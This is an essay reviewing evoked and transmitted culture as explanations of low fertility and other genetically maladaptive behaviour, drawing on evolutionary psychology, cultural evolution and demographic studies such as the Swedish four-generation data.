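# Evoked versus transmitted culture as explanations of genetically maladaptive behavior

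## The question and the two explanations

Evoked culture and transmitted culture are two explanations of why groups of people behave differently. According to the first, people everywhere share one evolved psychology, and different local conditions bring out different behavior. According to the second, people adopt ideas, norms and practices from those around them, and these differ from group to group. Researchers apply both explanations to ordinary variation in diet, marriage or inheritance, and to harder cases in which people seem to act against their own reproduction.

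The small modern family is the usual example. Across the world, and most of all in the richest populations, women now start having children later than they once did and have far fewer of them. Demographers call a lasting shift from large to small families a fertility transition. A common measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through current age-specific birth rates. Many of the people involved could raise more children than they do, and they seem to be choosing not to. Nettle and Heintz note in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective* that people can say what they intend about having children, and that these intentions are among the strongest predictors of what they do. Natural selection shaped human minds by favoring traits that left more descendants, so it is odd that people with plenty of food and money choose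 to have few children.

An individual's genetic fitness is the long-run contribution of that individual's genes to later generations. It includes the contribution made through relatives (biologists then call it inclusive fitness), so a childless woman whose help lets her sister raise two more children still has some. A behavior is maladaptive if it yields lower genetic fitness than an alternative open to the same person. Stopping at one child may be a couple's best option for genetic fitness during a famine, but it may be maladaptive for a couple with a secure income and a spare bedroom. Calling the behavior maladaptive implies nothing about whether the couple are happy or sensible.

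People learn some of their behavior by trial and error and much of it socially, by watching, listening to and asking others. Social learning can be vertical (from parents to children), oblique (from other adults of the older generation, such as teachers, priests and aunts, to the young) or horizontal (between peers). Genes are transmitted only vertically. A preference for small families would tend to die out if it were also transmitted only vertically, because the people who held it would have fewer children to learn it. But teachers and friends can pass it on however few children they have. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson therefore argue that learning from people other than one's parents gives "selfish memes" (ideas that spread at the expense of their carriers' genes) considerable opportunity to evolve.

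### Tooby and Cosmides's jukebox

The distinction between evoked and transmitted culture arose from a dispute over whether evolutionary theory was useful to the social sciences. In the 1970s, the biologist E. O. Wilson offered evolutionary explanations of human aggression, religion and homosexuality. Critics accused him of genetic determinism and of ignoring culture (Brown and Richerson, 2014). Tooby and Cosmides (1992) addressed the second criticism in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, one of the founding texts of evolutionary psychology.

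Tooby and Cosmides disputed an argument that they thought most social scientists accepted. The argument has three steps. First, infants in every population start out with essentially the same endowment. Second, adults in different populations think and act differently. Third, because something constant can't explain something that varies, the differences must come from information that each group hands down. Tooby and Cosmides accepted the first two steps, including the claim that genetic differences don't explain the differences between groups, but rejected the third.

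To show the gap, they asked readers to imagine that extraterrestrials had replaced every human being with a jukebox. The jukeboxes are identical, and each has thousands of songs, a clock, a device that detects its location, and a circuit that picks a song according to the place, date and time. All the jukeboxes in Rio would be playing one song, and all those in Beijing would be playing another. Each city's song would change over the years. A jukebox carried from Rio to Beijing would stop playing Rio's song and appear to adopt Beijing's. An observer would find everything usually taken as evidence of culture, even though no jukebox had learned anything from another.

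The thought experiment illustrates that similarity within groups and difference between them are not enough to show that people learned a behavior from one another, even if newcomers end up behaving like the locals. It does not establish whether any particular human difference is evoked in this way. Tooby and Cosmides called the jukebox an "unrealistically extreme" case, and said that settling a real one would require knowing which psychological mechanisms are involved and what inputs they take. Their human example was that ecological conditions may evoke the differences between hunter-gatherer groups in attitudes toward sharing.

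Tooby and Cosmides also recognized culture in the ordinary sense, in which some representations begin in one mind and appear in others because observers reconstruct them from what they see and hear. They called this "epidemiological" culture. They avoided "transmitted", which is still in common use, because it implies that the person being copied is the cause, when in their view the learner's own inferences are mostly responsible. They expected evoked and epidemiological culture to operate together. A drought or a war might evoke new attitudes in everyone it affects, and those attitudes would make some ideas more attractive and help them spread from person to person.

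### Boyd and Richerson's reply

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who had been modelling cultural change mathematically since the 1980s, accepted much of this. They agreed that learning of any kind needs a mind that already contains a lot of structure. But they disagreed about where the content of human differences comes from, and they used the example of a boat to make their case.

For at least 80 generations, hunters in the North American Arctic built kayaks from driftwood, bone, sinew and skin. The boats sometimes weighed less than 15 kilograms, could sustain speeds of up to 7 knots, and were strong enough for rough, freezing seas. A kayak meets Tooby and Cosmides's own definition of an adaptation, since it develops reliably in each generation and solves a recurrent problem of survival. But Arctic conditions are too local, and human environments change too fast, for natural selection to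 have encoded kayak design in the genes. Hunters learned the design from other people, who had learned it from others before them, with small improvements along the way.

Boyd and Richerson add their own thought experiment. They suggest that if a troop of baboons from the wetlands of the Okavango Delta were released in the desert of western Namibia, they would soon behave much like the baboons already there, because most of what a baboon needs to know is built in. But a person left on an Arctic beach with driftwood and sealskins would almost certainly fail to make a usable kayak, even after reading about kayaks. The handbook chapter *Cultural evolution* (2015) makes the same point with educated, well-equipped explorers who floundered in unfamiliar country. On this view, the jukebox comparison fits baboons fairly well but doesn't fit people. Boyd and Richerson did not run the baboon experiment,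 so their claim about its result is a guess. Their claim about people has more support, because human foragers have lived in the Arctic, in the Kalahari and on the California coast by very different methods, each of which requires specialized knowledge.

A preference or a mood is much simpler than a kayak and could be built in, so not every difference between groups has to be like the kayak. But Boyd and Richerson extend the argument past technology. Nobody can easily test by experience what sort of person to marry, or how to divide a life between work and family. On such questions, they argue, people mostly accept what they find around them, so much of individual behavior comes from others with little change.

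They think evolution could not have removed the disadvantage of this habit of acceptance. A mind that can learn about kayaks, medicines and marriage customs cannot also be an expert judge of each. People have to be credulous to benefit from what earlier generations worked out, and credulous people will sometimes adopt beliefs that harm their fitness. Selection can reduce this harm only by also reducing some of the benefit. This matters for the fertility puzzle because maladaptive behavior can then appear even in an environment that has not changed.

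### When each kind of culture lowers fitness

Tooby and Cosmides proposed evoked culture to explain local variation, not maladaptation, and the variation it explains is often useful to the people who show it. Nettle gives an example in *Beyond nature versus culture*. People in populations prone to food shortage tend to find larger bodies attractive, while those in affluent Western populations prefer relatively thin ones. Fat is a reserve against hunger but a burden when food is steady, so preferences that shifted with the food supply would be useful in both settings. In an experiment that Nettle cites, Nelson and Morrison asked male students what body size they preferred either before or after a meal, and the hungry students preferred significantly heavier bodies. Students who felt short of money also tended to prefer heavier bodies. A preference that changes with a meal is hard to explain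 as copied from others. The effect is in the same direction as the difference between societies, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that difference has the same cause.

Evoked responses are adaptive only as far as present conditions resemble the ones in which they evolved. The evoked account therefore explains behavior that lowers fitness by adding the premise that the environment has changed faster than genes, so a response that used to raise fitness no longer does. This is called mismatch, or adaptive lag. For example, some early evolutionary psychologists argued that selection had given people a desire for sex but no separate desire for children, because sex used to lead to children reliably enough. Contraception breaks that link. If they were right, populations with easy access to it would have fewer births even if nobody had learned to want a small family.

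Transmitted culture can also be genetically adaptive or maladaptive. The kayak helped the people who learned to build it. The Shakers, an American Protestant sect, taught celibacy, so members who kept the rule gave up having children. Such a sect can last only by recruiting other people's children, and Boyd and Richerson mention the Shakers as one that recruited too few.

| Source of the difference between groups | Maintains or raises genetic fitness | Lowers genetic fitness |
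|---|---|---|
| Evoked by local conditions | Preference for heavier partners where food runs short | Fewer births where contraception separates sex from childbearing (a proposed case) |
| Transmitted between people | Kayak building in the Arctic | Celibacy among the Shakers |

A behavior can go from adaptive to maladaptive while its source, evoked or transmitted, stays the same. Many societies forbid certain meats, and Nettle attributes this to the risk of testing them for oneself, because animals carry live pathogens and eating the wrong meat once can cause a lasting infection. Testing fruit is less risky, since a mistake usually causes only a brief illness, and lasting taboos on fruit are not widely recorded. A meat taboo may therefore begin as good advice. It can also survive for centuries after the danger has gone, because the people who keep it have no safe way to find that out. So showing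 that a behavior is maladaptive doesn't show whether it is evoked or transmitted.

### Human behavioral ecology, and whether the two accounts compete

Researchers in a third tradition, human behavioral ecology, mostly set aside the question of source. They treat behavior as a response to local advantages and disadvantages and judge it by its effect on fitness. Holden, Sear and Mace, for example, asked why some societies pass wealth through sons and others through daughters. Wealth may do more for a son's reproduction than for a daughter's, particularly if the wealth is cattle. But a son's supposed children may not be his, whereas a daughter's children are certainly hers. Parents should therefore favor sons where the extra benefit outweighs the risk that a son's children are another man's, and daughters where it doesn't. Nettle reports that the pattern across societies fits this prediction,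 as inheritance through the female line is generally found where extramarital sex is common and large transferable resources such as cattle are absent.

He reads this as evoked culture, but the cost-benefit argument doesn't require that reading. Herding families might each have responded to their own circumstances, or they might have copied neighbors who were doing well. In a comment on Nettle's essay, Robin Dunbar argues that a fitness explanation holds equally well whether people arrive at the behavior by trial and error, social learning or a genetic program. Behavioral ecology can thus show that a behavior increases fitness without showing how people came to adopt it. Low fertility in rich countries is a problem for behavioral ecology, and its practitioners, as Nettle notes, have readily conceded that people in modern conditions do not always make the decisions that maximize fitness.

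Nettle argues more broadly that evoked and transmitted culture are compatible with each other and with an evolutionary view of human beings. He starts with grasshoppers, many species of which grow dark on burnt ground and green in grass. The surroundings determine an individual's color, but natural selection produced the capacity to respond to them, since dark insects on burnt ground are harder for predators to see. He thinks social influence on people works the same way. Evolved mechanisms make people open to it, so a behavior can be cultural and still be part of biology. The two kinds of culture can also combine in a single behavior. Men who compete for mates may everywhere feel an evoked urge to compete for status, while tradition determines whether they do it by jousting, wrestling or praise-singing.

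Nettle leaves open how much of human variation belongs to each kind, and others doubt that anyone can always tell the two apart. W. G. Runciman, replying to Nettle, thinks the distinction works well enough for mate choice or parental care but gets progressively harder to use for attitudes, beliefs and ways of life. His example is war. Young men respond to threats against their kin, their elders have taught them to admire bravery, and a charismatic leader may also have stirred them up. It isn't clear how an observer would weigh the three influences. Nettle has since moved in this direction. He and Heintz write that culture is "always evoked, but also always epidemiological". Their example is language. Whether a child speaks Mandarin or Swahili depends on the people around the child, and the ability to learn either comes from a psychology that all children share.

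That seems right about culture in general, but it leaves room for disagreement about particular differences. Every behavior needs an evolved mind, so the presence of one doesn't show whether a difference between two groups is evoked or transmitted. That depends on the input that makes the groups differ, which can vary from case to case. Suppose a couple have two children but would have had five if they had lived among people who admired large families, with the same income, the same risks to their children and the same access to contraception. Their small family is then at least partly transmitted. It is evoked if they would have stopped at two whatever the people around them did or thought.

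## Showing that a behavior lowers genetic fitness

Researchers have to show that a behavior lowers genetic fitness before they use evoked or transmitted culture to explain the loss, and low birth rates alone do not show this. If having two children leaves a couple with the most descendants, stopping at two does not lower their fitness. Evoked or transmitted culture could still explain why they differ from couples elsewhere, but there would be no loss of fitness to explain.

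Low national fertility rates do not by themselves show that having few children lowers a person's genetic fitness. The United Nations' 2024 revision of *World Population Prospects* put the world's total fertility rate at about 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the rate at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. South Korea's rate for 2024 was about 0.75. Comparing these rates with 2.1 shows whether people are having enough children to keep a population's size constant, but a test of fitness has to compare a person's choice with the alternatives open to that person. If a second child in Seoul really ruined the prospects of both children, stopping at one could be the best a couple there could do, even while the population shrank. The total fertility rate also falls temporarily when women postpone births.

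### Choosing the alternative

The fair comparison is with the same couple, on the same income and in the same health, having one or two more children, rather than as many as physically possible. Mace (2014), in *When not to have another baby*, describes a "Darwinian demon" that reproduces at the maximum rate, and argues that it would not succeed in the real world because births are hard on the mother and siblings compete for what their parents can give. Other animals also reproduce below their maximum rate. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, write that birds in variable conditions adjust the number of eggs they lay in ways that tend to maximize the number of surviving young.

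Kaplan and colleagues propose that many educated people have fewer children than they want because they start late, when their ability to conceive is already falling. For a woman of 42, having a third child may no longer be an available alternative. If one of her choices reduced her number of descendants, it was probably the choice to wait at 27, so that is the behavior to test.

A measure of genetic fitness also has to include effects on relatives. Mace argues that where low fertility is a stable feature of behavior, and nothing prevents people from having more children, it can only be an adaptation if it benefits kin or existing children. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece or nephew carries a quarter, so a person who has one fewer child would have to help produce two extra nieces or nephews to make up the loss. Babysitting for a sister who was going to have two children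 anyway doesn't make up any of the loss unless it improves those children's chances of surviving and reproducing.

### The quality-quantity argument

The main argument that small families are adaptive is that parents have limited time and money, so each extra child leaves less for the others. Biologists call this the trade-off between quantity and quality, where a child's quality means its ability to survive and reproduce. A couple with two well-supported children could therefore have more descendants in the long run than a couple with four who had to share.

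How much better would the two have to do? Suppose a parent has *n* children, and each child leaves *w(n)* descendants on average, counted in some later generation. The parent's total is *n* × *w(n)*. Two children beat four only if

2 × *w(2)* > 4 × *w(4)*, which means *w(2)* > 2 × *w(4)*.

Each of the two must leave more than twice as many descendants as each of the four would have left, because exactly twice as many would only match the four's total.

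High child mortality can produce a ratio like that. If nine in ten children survive in families of two but only four in ten do in families of four, the smaller family raises 1.8 adults on average and the larger one 1.6. But in a rich country nearly every child survives. If all the children in the smaller family and 95 percent of those in the larger one reach adulthood, the families raise 2 and 3.8 adults on average. The smaller family can then have more grandchildren only if its children have more children each. If the larger family's surviving children average 1.8 children each, the smaller family's would have to average more than 3.4.

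There is evidence of this trade-off in poorer populations. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) followed three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. Clergymen were legally obliged to record births and deaths accurately, so the researchers could count each woman's children and grandchildren. They reported a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children did. So the defense relies on a trade-off that does occur in humans, but whether it is still large enough in rich countries to support the defense is an empirical question.

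The review *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* gives reasons to expect stronger competition between siblings as countries develop. Children stop contributing work, fewer relatives are around to help, and schooling takes longer. These changes make large families more harmful to the children's careers. But the defense works only if the better careers of children from small families lead to more descendants.

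### Choosing a measure and a number of generations

Biologists most often measure reproductive success by the number of children who survive to maturity (Sear 2015, *Evolutionary Contributions to the Study of Human Fertility*). This measure captures deaths in childhood but misses any later effects of a parent's choices. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003), in *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility*, give the sensible rule that counting offspring who survive to reproduce is enough unless a parent's fertility also affects the production and survival of grandchildren, in which case the count must include later generations.

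The quality-quantity defense predicts such effects, and they could build up slowly. A family that gained 26 percent in each of three generations would double its descendants, even though a study of any one generation would find only a modest advantage. A test that stops at children is therefore too short, and one that stops at grandchildren may also be too short.

Differences in generation length also complicate longer counts. Take two lineages in which each woman leaves 1.5 surviving daughters, one with generations of 25 years and the other with generations of 30. After 150 years, the lineage with shorter generations has grown about 11-fold and the other about 8-fold. If each woman leaves only 0.8 daughters, the lineage with shorter generations instead falls to 26 percent of its starting size and the other to 33 percent, because the first has shrunk for one more generation. For the same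 number of children, early childbearing thus raises long-run growth in an expanding population but can lower it in a shrinking one.

### Men in Albuquerque

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues tested the defense in 1995 with data on about 7,100 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. If small families increase fitness through the next generation, men with a moderate number of children should have the most grandchildren, but these men did not. Children from smaller families got more education and had higher incomes, yet they did not have more children themselves. Kaplan and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that modern fertility behavior does not maximize fitness.

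This rules out a quick reproductive benefit among these men, but an advantage in wealth might take more than a generation to produce extra descendants.

### Four generations in Sweden

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, looked for a fitness benefit of low fertility that might appear in later generations. They began with 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used Swedish registers to find their descendants up to the end of 2009. They could trace 96 percent of the original group. Their sample was also more representative than earlier ones. By their account, the Albuquerque researchers had recruited men opportunistically at service stations, and a 2001 study had used American military personnel and German physicians.

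By 2009, some great-grandchildren of the original group had children of their own, while others were not yet born. Goodman and colleagues therefore estimated each living descendant's reproductive value, meaning the number of further children the person could expect, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this by the share of genes inherited from the original member (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, an eighth for a great-grandchild) and added up the results. A ten-year-old great-grandchild who could expect 1.8 children would contribute 1.8 × 0.125, or about 0.23. A seventy-year-old daughter would contribute nothing herself, though her children and grandchildren would.

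Small families did bring social advantages. People who grew up in families of seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations lower than people from families of one or two, after adjustment for their parents' social position and several circumstances of their birth. They were also much less likely to enter university. Most of these effects persisted, more weakly, among the original parents' grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Having few siblings helped most in families that already had high status.

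But the advantages did not lead to more descendants. The number of children that members of the original group had correlated closely with their estimated fitness (0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation). Some correlation is inevitable, because people with no children have no grandchildren, so the shape of the relationship matters more. Estimated fitness rose in an almost straight line across the full range of family sizes, without flattening at the top. If small families were best in the long run, it would have peaked at a moderate number of children and then fallen. The average member had 1.7 children, far below the number associated with the highest fitness.

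The study also shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The table gives each measure's correlation with estimated fitness, followed by two group differences, measured in standard deviations. For the differences, a plus sign means that people from large families, or from unskilled manual families, scored higher.

| Measure for the original group | Correlation with estimated fitness | Raised in a family of 7 or more children, compared with 1–2 | Born to unskilled manual parents, compared with higher non-manual |
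|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.84 | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| Grandchildren | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.12 |
| Great-grandchildren born by 2009 | 0.73 | +0.24 | +0.20 |
| Estimated fitness | – | +0.12 | −0.10 |

Goodman and colleagues recommend counting descendants in the youngest completed generation. Grandchildren were a better guide than great-grandchildren, even though they are a generation closer, because their generation was essentially complete by 2009. Counting only great-grandchildren would wrongly suggest that low social position was an advantage, because the poorer lineages had children younger and so more of their great-grandchildren had been born by then.

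The column on family size also shows that small families did not break even. To make up for their small number, children from these families needed to leave several times as many descendants each as children from families of seven or more, but they left slightly fewer. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many children they had, but those from small families had significantly lower estimated fitness.

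This evidence is observational, and couples with better health or more money might have both more children and more successful ones, which would hide a real trade-off. The adjustments for parental social position and circumstances at birth account for some of these differences, and the straight-line relationship also appeared separately in families of high and low status. Other differences could remain, but they seem unlikely to be large enough to hide an effect that more than doubles each child's descendants.

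The estimate of fitness also assumes that Swedish birth and death rates stay as they were in 2009 and apply equally to every lineage. If the descendants of small families have an advantage that only appears later, this method can't detect it. It also leaves out help to siblings, nieces and nephews, so it measures direct fitness, which is only part of inclusive fitness. The original group had most of their children before the contraceptive pill, in one region of a country with a strong welfare state, and Goodman and colleagues call for replication elsewhere. Bolund et al. (2017) considered whether a count of children is a good measure of fitness and compared the Swedish result with conflicting results from other populations. Researchers have to check the measure in each population before relying on it.

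I would still take the Swedish result as strong evidence against the ordinary quality-quantity defense in that population.

### Social mobility, crises and insurance

Other defenders of the idea that small families are adaptive accept that they lower genetic fitness in ordinary times, or on average, and look for a benefit elsewhere. Many of their arguments began as theory. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, researchers in many early studies of low fertility asked whether it could be adaptive in the long run but did not examine people's actual behavior.

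One proposal is that having fewer children can raise parents' fitness in a stratified society where people at the bottom often fail to reproduce, because parents with several children risk letting some of them sink that far. The Swedish data give this some support, since men from poorer families were more often childless. But the link between high parental status and having more children did not last beyond the first generation. Growing up with many siblings lowered people's education and income but not their estimated fitness, so parents did not gain fitness by having fewer children.

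Another argument is about survival in rare disasters. Population growth compounds across generations, so a single very bad generation can undo several good ones. For example, if good and bad generations alternate, one lineage might multiply by 3 in the good ones and 0.2 in the bad ones, while a steadier lineage multiplies by 1.5 in the good ones and 1 in the bad ones. The first has the higher average, 1.6 against 1.25, but after each pair of generations it has shrunk to 0.6 times its earlier size, while the second has grown to 1.5 times. If wealth protects people in a famine or a war, and small families keep their wealth together, a lineage with few heirs might outlast a more numerous one.

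How selective a crisis must be to cancel the genetic lead of a larger family depends on whether children from large families go on to have large families themselves. Suppose one couple has four children and another has two, and all their descendants then have families of equal size. The first couple's lead stays at two to one, so a crisis cancels it if their descendants are half as likely to survive as the second couple's. If each lineage keeps its own family size, the lead grows to eight to one after three generations, and the crisis has to be far more selective. The Swedish figures are closer to the first case, because people from very large families had hardly more children than people from small ones.

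The argument could be right, but it lacks a case in which this has happened. Sweden had no famine and no war on its own soil between 1915 and 2009, so the outcomes of the Uppsala descendants don't test the argument. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reports that modelers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which lineages that breed late and have few children persist at the expense of those that breed early and have many. She adds that low-fertility families must at some point turn their advantage into descendants, and that no evidence had shown them doing so. A convincing study would need to follow rich and poor lineages of different family sizes through a collapse and find that those from small families survived much more often.

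The remaining defense is that extra births are insurance. Where many children die and nobody can predict which, parents who want to be sure of an heir need to have several. As child mortality falls, they can have fewer without raising their risk of being left with none. The Finnish study *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* fits this idea. It found that a mother's risk of raising no child to adulthood stayed low while mothers were having fewer children and starting later.

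That may help to explain a fall from six births to three. It is much weaker evidence that a family of one or two is adaptive, because making sure some children survive is a different goal from leaving the most descendants. If each child has a 98 percent chance of reaching adulthood, and the risks are independent, a mother of two has a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing both. A third child would barely raise the chance that at least one survives, so a parent who wanted only that would reasonably stop at two. But a third child would still raise her expected number of surviving children by half, and in the Swedish data larger families did not lose that advantage later.

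## What the evoked account says and predicts

In the Swedish records, people with more children left more descendants, yet most people had small families. On the evoked account, they chose small families because modern conditions triggered responses that evolved under very different conditions.

### How a useful response becomes harmful

A reaction norm is the rule by which an organism behaves differently in different environments. A plant may produce thousands of times more seed in a wet year than in a dry one, even though its genes are the same in both.

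Such a rule can go wrong. For example, *Think about it all the time* (Rotkirch 2026) explains that a woman stops menstruating when she has too little body fat. For most of human history, being that thin usually meant that food was short, and a woman who could not feed herself was unlikely to have a baby that survived. Women whose bodies suspended reproduction at such times would have left more surviving children. Today a dieter or distance runner can be equally thin while having plenty of food. Her periods may still stop, because her body follows the same rule even though her fat no longer indicates how much food she will have.

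In symbols, *b* = *r*(*c*), where *c* is the cue (body fat), *b* is the response and *r* is the rule. Selection favored the rule that worked best on average when the cue was a guide to something the body couldn't detect directly, such as next season's food. Mismatch begins when the cue stops being a guide to this but the rule stays the same. It can also begin when the response loses its old effect, for example when sex no longer leads to births.

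People don't respond to fitness itself because nobody can see how many great-grandchildren a choice will bring. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*, Tooby and Cosmides argue that a mind built as a general maximizer of inclusive fitness is impossible even in principle. People instead have a large set of specialized mechanisms, which took roughly their present form in the Pleistocene, the long period of foraging before agriculture. Tooby and Cosmides name the number of offspring as one area where there is no reason to expect modern behavior to be adaptive.

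### Sex, status and surviving children

The simplest proposed mismatch is that contraception separates sex from births. This explanation assumes that selection gave people no separate desire for children, but many people do long for a child. In Finnish surveys that Rotkirch describes, about one in seven respondents aged 20 to 59 first felt "baby fever" when they fell in love or were in a steady relationship, and a similar share first felt it when a friend or relative had a baby. Some of this longing may be learned, but it still counts against the idea that people have children only as a by-product of sex.

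A second proposal concerns status. UnHerd's *Why have people stopped having children?* (2024) suggests that selection produced a psychology geared toward maximizing status, which once led to the most surviving descendants. Colleran agrees that wealth and status affected reproduction for most of human history. In a modern economy, people often gain status through long training, demanding jobs and life in expensive cities. These take up time and money needed to raise children, so seeking status can now reduce births.

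People may also respond to how many children survive. Suppose parents keep having children until they can expect three to reach adulthood. If half of all children die, they have six births, and if 2 percent die, they have about three. Where a family could feed at most three, this rule gave the best available result, but following it would leave a couple who could now raise five with two fewer. Real responses to mortality are probably less tidy than this invented rule.

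There is some evidence that deaths affect the timing of births. Rotkirch and her colleagues used register data on mothers and fathers born in Finland between 1960 and 1980. As they predicted, people who had lost a parent or sibling had their first child earlier, and people who stood to lose more income through parenthood had theirs later. The two effects were independent. The data couldn't show whether bereaved people were responding to a sign that life is short or to the loss of relatives who would have helped. Bereaved families may also differ from others in health or income, and having a first child earlier doesn't necessarily mean having more children.

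### Kaplan's embodied-capital theory

Kaplan and colleagues developed the most fully worked-out theory in this area. It is one of a family of theories about how market economies alter the trade-off between the number of children and investment in each. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* describes these theories as perhaps the most prominent explanations of fertility decline.

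Embodied capital is anything built up in the body that helps a person survive and produce later, such as strength, immune function, skill and knowledge. Foragers need a lot of it because they depend on nutritious foods that are hard to get, such as game. They don't reach their peak at the most difficult kinds of foraging until their mid-thirties. Forager children eat more than they produce until late adolescence or early adulthood, whereas chimpanzees can feed themselves from about age six. Kaplan and colleagues argue that selection therefore made parents sensitive to how much a child would gain from further learning, and willing to support children for longer when the gain was large.

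Among foragers, food connected this psychology to the number of births. Almost all their wealth was energy stored in people's bodies, and a better-fed woman conceives more easily, so a family that produced more food would have more children without planning to. Land, cattle and money largely broke this connection, because a woman's ovaries respond to her energy supply, not her savings. Food alone would predict larger families in rich countries, but *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* points out that families became smaller even though industrialization brought more calories and less physical work.

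In a made-up example, parents still act to maximize the total wealth their children will produce. A couple has 12 units to spend on raising children and can spend 2 on each of six or 6 on each of two. Children who receive 6 units are better trained and earn much more.

| | Six children | Two children |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on each child | 2 | 6 |
| Adult income of each child | 10 | 40 |
| Combined income of the children | 60 | 80 |
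| Grandchildren, if each 10 units of income supports one | 6 | 8 |
| Grandchildren, if every child has two regardless of income | 12 | 4 |

The family of two produces more wealth than the larger family, whether or not wealth leads to more births. It also produces more grandchildren if wealth does lead to more births, but only a third as many if it doesn't.

Wage labor then raised the reward for training. A hunter's skill eventually levels off, but in an economy that pays for education there is nearly always another qualification to get, and Colleran describes the investment as potentially unlimited. Falling mortality strengthened the effect, since an educated child was more likely to live through a long career. It also raised the expected cost of each birth, because more children survived to need feeding and schooling. This gave parents a further reason to have fewer children and spend more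 on each.

Kaplan and colleagues use this to explain why the wealthy reduced their fertility first. Their children already died less often, and educated parents could teach more effectively, so these children gained more from extra schooling. Public health and public education later gave poorer families similar incentives.

The theory is only partly about mismatch. Parents who save for university are judging their circumstances correctly, because education does raise wages. The mismatch is that they value this income, or the skills that bring it, as though it would still lead to more descendants. Colleran therefore lists the theory as making partial use of adaptive lag. Kaplan and colleagues found a good deal of support for their hypotheses in American data, but they did not consider the tests definitive, partly because they had run some of the analyses before developing the hypotheses.

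### Hanson's list of misfirings

Most mismatch explanations are much less developed than Kaplan's. The economist Robin Hanson listed nine in a 2026 Overcoming Bias post, *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*. He calls them "misfiring" stories, in which habits that used to be adaptive respond to cues that no longer track what they once did:

- Contraception allows people to follow their usual norms about fun and mating with fewer births.
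- The pursuit of status leads to city life and long education, which conflict with having children.
- Freedom is a mark of status, and people with more of it have fewer children.
- Modern media show high-status lives in detail and raise expectations.
- Pensions replace children as security in old age.
- Entertainment has become more absorbing.
- Fewer relatives live nearby to help with children.
- Dense cities feel overpopulated.
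- Indoor life disturbs exposure to light and daily rhythms.

The education explanation is close to Kaplan's theory and is the best supported. The pension explanation may not involve an evolved cue at all, because a couple who know that the state will support them in old age can work out for themselves that they no longer need children for this. Pensions also came too late to explain how the decline began. Germany introduced the first national old-age pension in 1889, well after French fertility had started to fall.

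Parents would plausibly have fewer children if no grandmother lived nearby, and Rotkirch lists support from relatives among the things that encourage childbearing. Yet in the Finnish registers, people whose parents or siblings had died had their first child earlier, and Rotkirch and her colleagues had expected losing help to have this effect. Perhaps distance and death act as different cues, or perhaps people without help start having children earlier but stop sooner, and proponents of the kin explanation need to specify which.

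The media story has a similar problem. If people constantly see lives more glamorous than their own, they may feel too poor or unsuccessful to start a family. But in the "Kings and Queens" theory, which Hanson wrote about in 2021 and Richard Hanania later discussed, people feel high in status because they live so much better than their ancestors did. Hanson has thus offered one theory in which people set their standards too high and another in which they overrate their own position. Both could be true of different people, but low fertility alone supports neither. A test would have to measure how people rate their own status and whether this predicts how many children they have.

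Hanson combines the list with a claim that cultural evolution has become too weak to correct such errors quickly. To estimate the effect, he asked five language models how much faster a healthier process would correct them, and took a middle figure of about 5.5 times. A commenter on Overcoming Bias reversed the premise and asked a model how much faster modern culture would make corrections. The answers mostly followed this premise too and gave speed-ups, so Hanson's estimate is weak evidence.

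### Predictions

If an evolved psychology and local conditions determine family size, people in similar conditions should have similar numbers of children whatever their ancestry, language or religion. For example, two villages with the same wages, schools and child mortality should have similar birth rates even if they speak different languages.

Birth rates should also change soon after conditions do, since nothing has to spread from person to person. How soon depends on the cue. A job offer might affect a couple's plans within months, but if people form their expectations about child survival while growing up, births could fall twenty years after child deaths do. A proponent has to say in advance when the cue acts, because otherwise almost any delay would fit the account. If the old conditions return, births should rise again.

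Migrants should converge on local behavior insofar as they face local conditions. Someone who moves to a rich city but can't get its better-paid jobs does not fully face those conditions. Nettle and Heintz add that experience during development can change the mature psychological mechanisms themselves, which the jukebox comparison leaves out. A person who migrates at 30 may therefore keep some responses from home, while one who arrives at three should resemble the locals more closely.

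The versions of the account differ over when a decline should begin and who should lead it.

| Proposed cause | Births should begin to fall when | Likely first group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex without conception | Effective contraceptives spread | People with access to them |
| Status striving | Status comes to require long training or heavy spending | People competing for high positions |
| Response to child survival | Fewer children die | Families with the lowest child mortality |
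| Embodied capital | Schooling pays more and deaths fall | Wealthier, better-educated families |

These predictions are hard to distinguish from those of transmitted culture if the "conditions" include other people's families. Rotkirch treats seeing babies as a reproductive cue, and cites an American experiment in which young adults who saw positive images of parenting reported a stronger longing for a child than control groups did. That response may well have evolved, but if a woman has a baby because her friends have had theirs, her choice depends on what the people around her do, so any resulting difference between groups is at least partly transmitted.

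### Decline without modern contraceptives

The contraceptive explanation fails for the start of Europe's fertility decline. Kaplan and colleagues date the first detectable fall in most of Europe to between 1880 and 1920, and the French transition to the beginning of the nineteenth century. UnHerd reports an earlier fall in France, from 4.5 to 3.5 children per woman between 1760 and 1800. The contraceptive pill went on sale only around 1960. Many couples relied on withdrawal or abstinence, and Colleran notes that natural methods have been critical in many fertility declines. Hanson's own earlier Overcoming Bias post, *Fertility Fall Still Puzzling*, observed that fertility had fallen a lot before contraceptive technology.

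The difficulty is about motive as well as dates. A couple on the pill can have as much sex as they like, but withdrawal takes self-control every time, and abstinence means giving up sex. People who cared about sex and were indifferent to family size would not use either method for years, so the couples who did must have wanted to avoid another birth.

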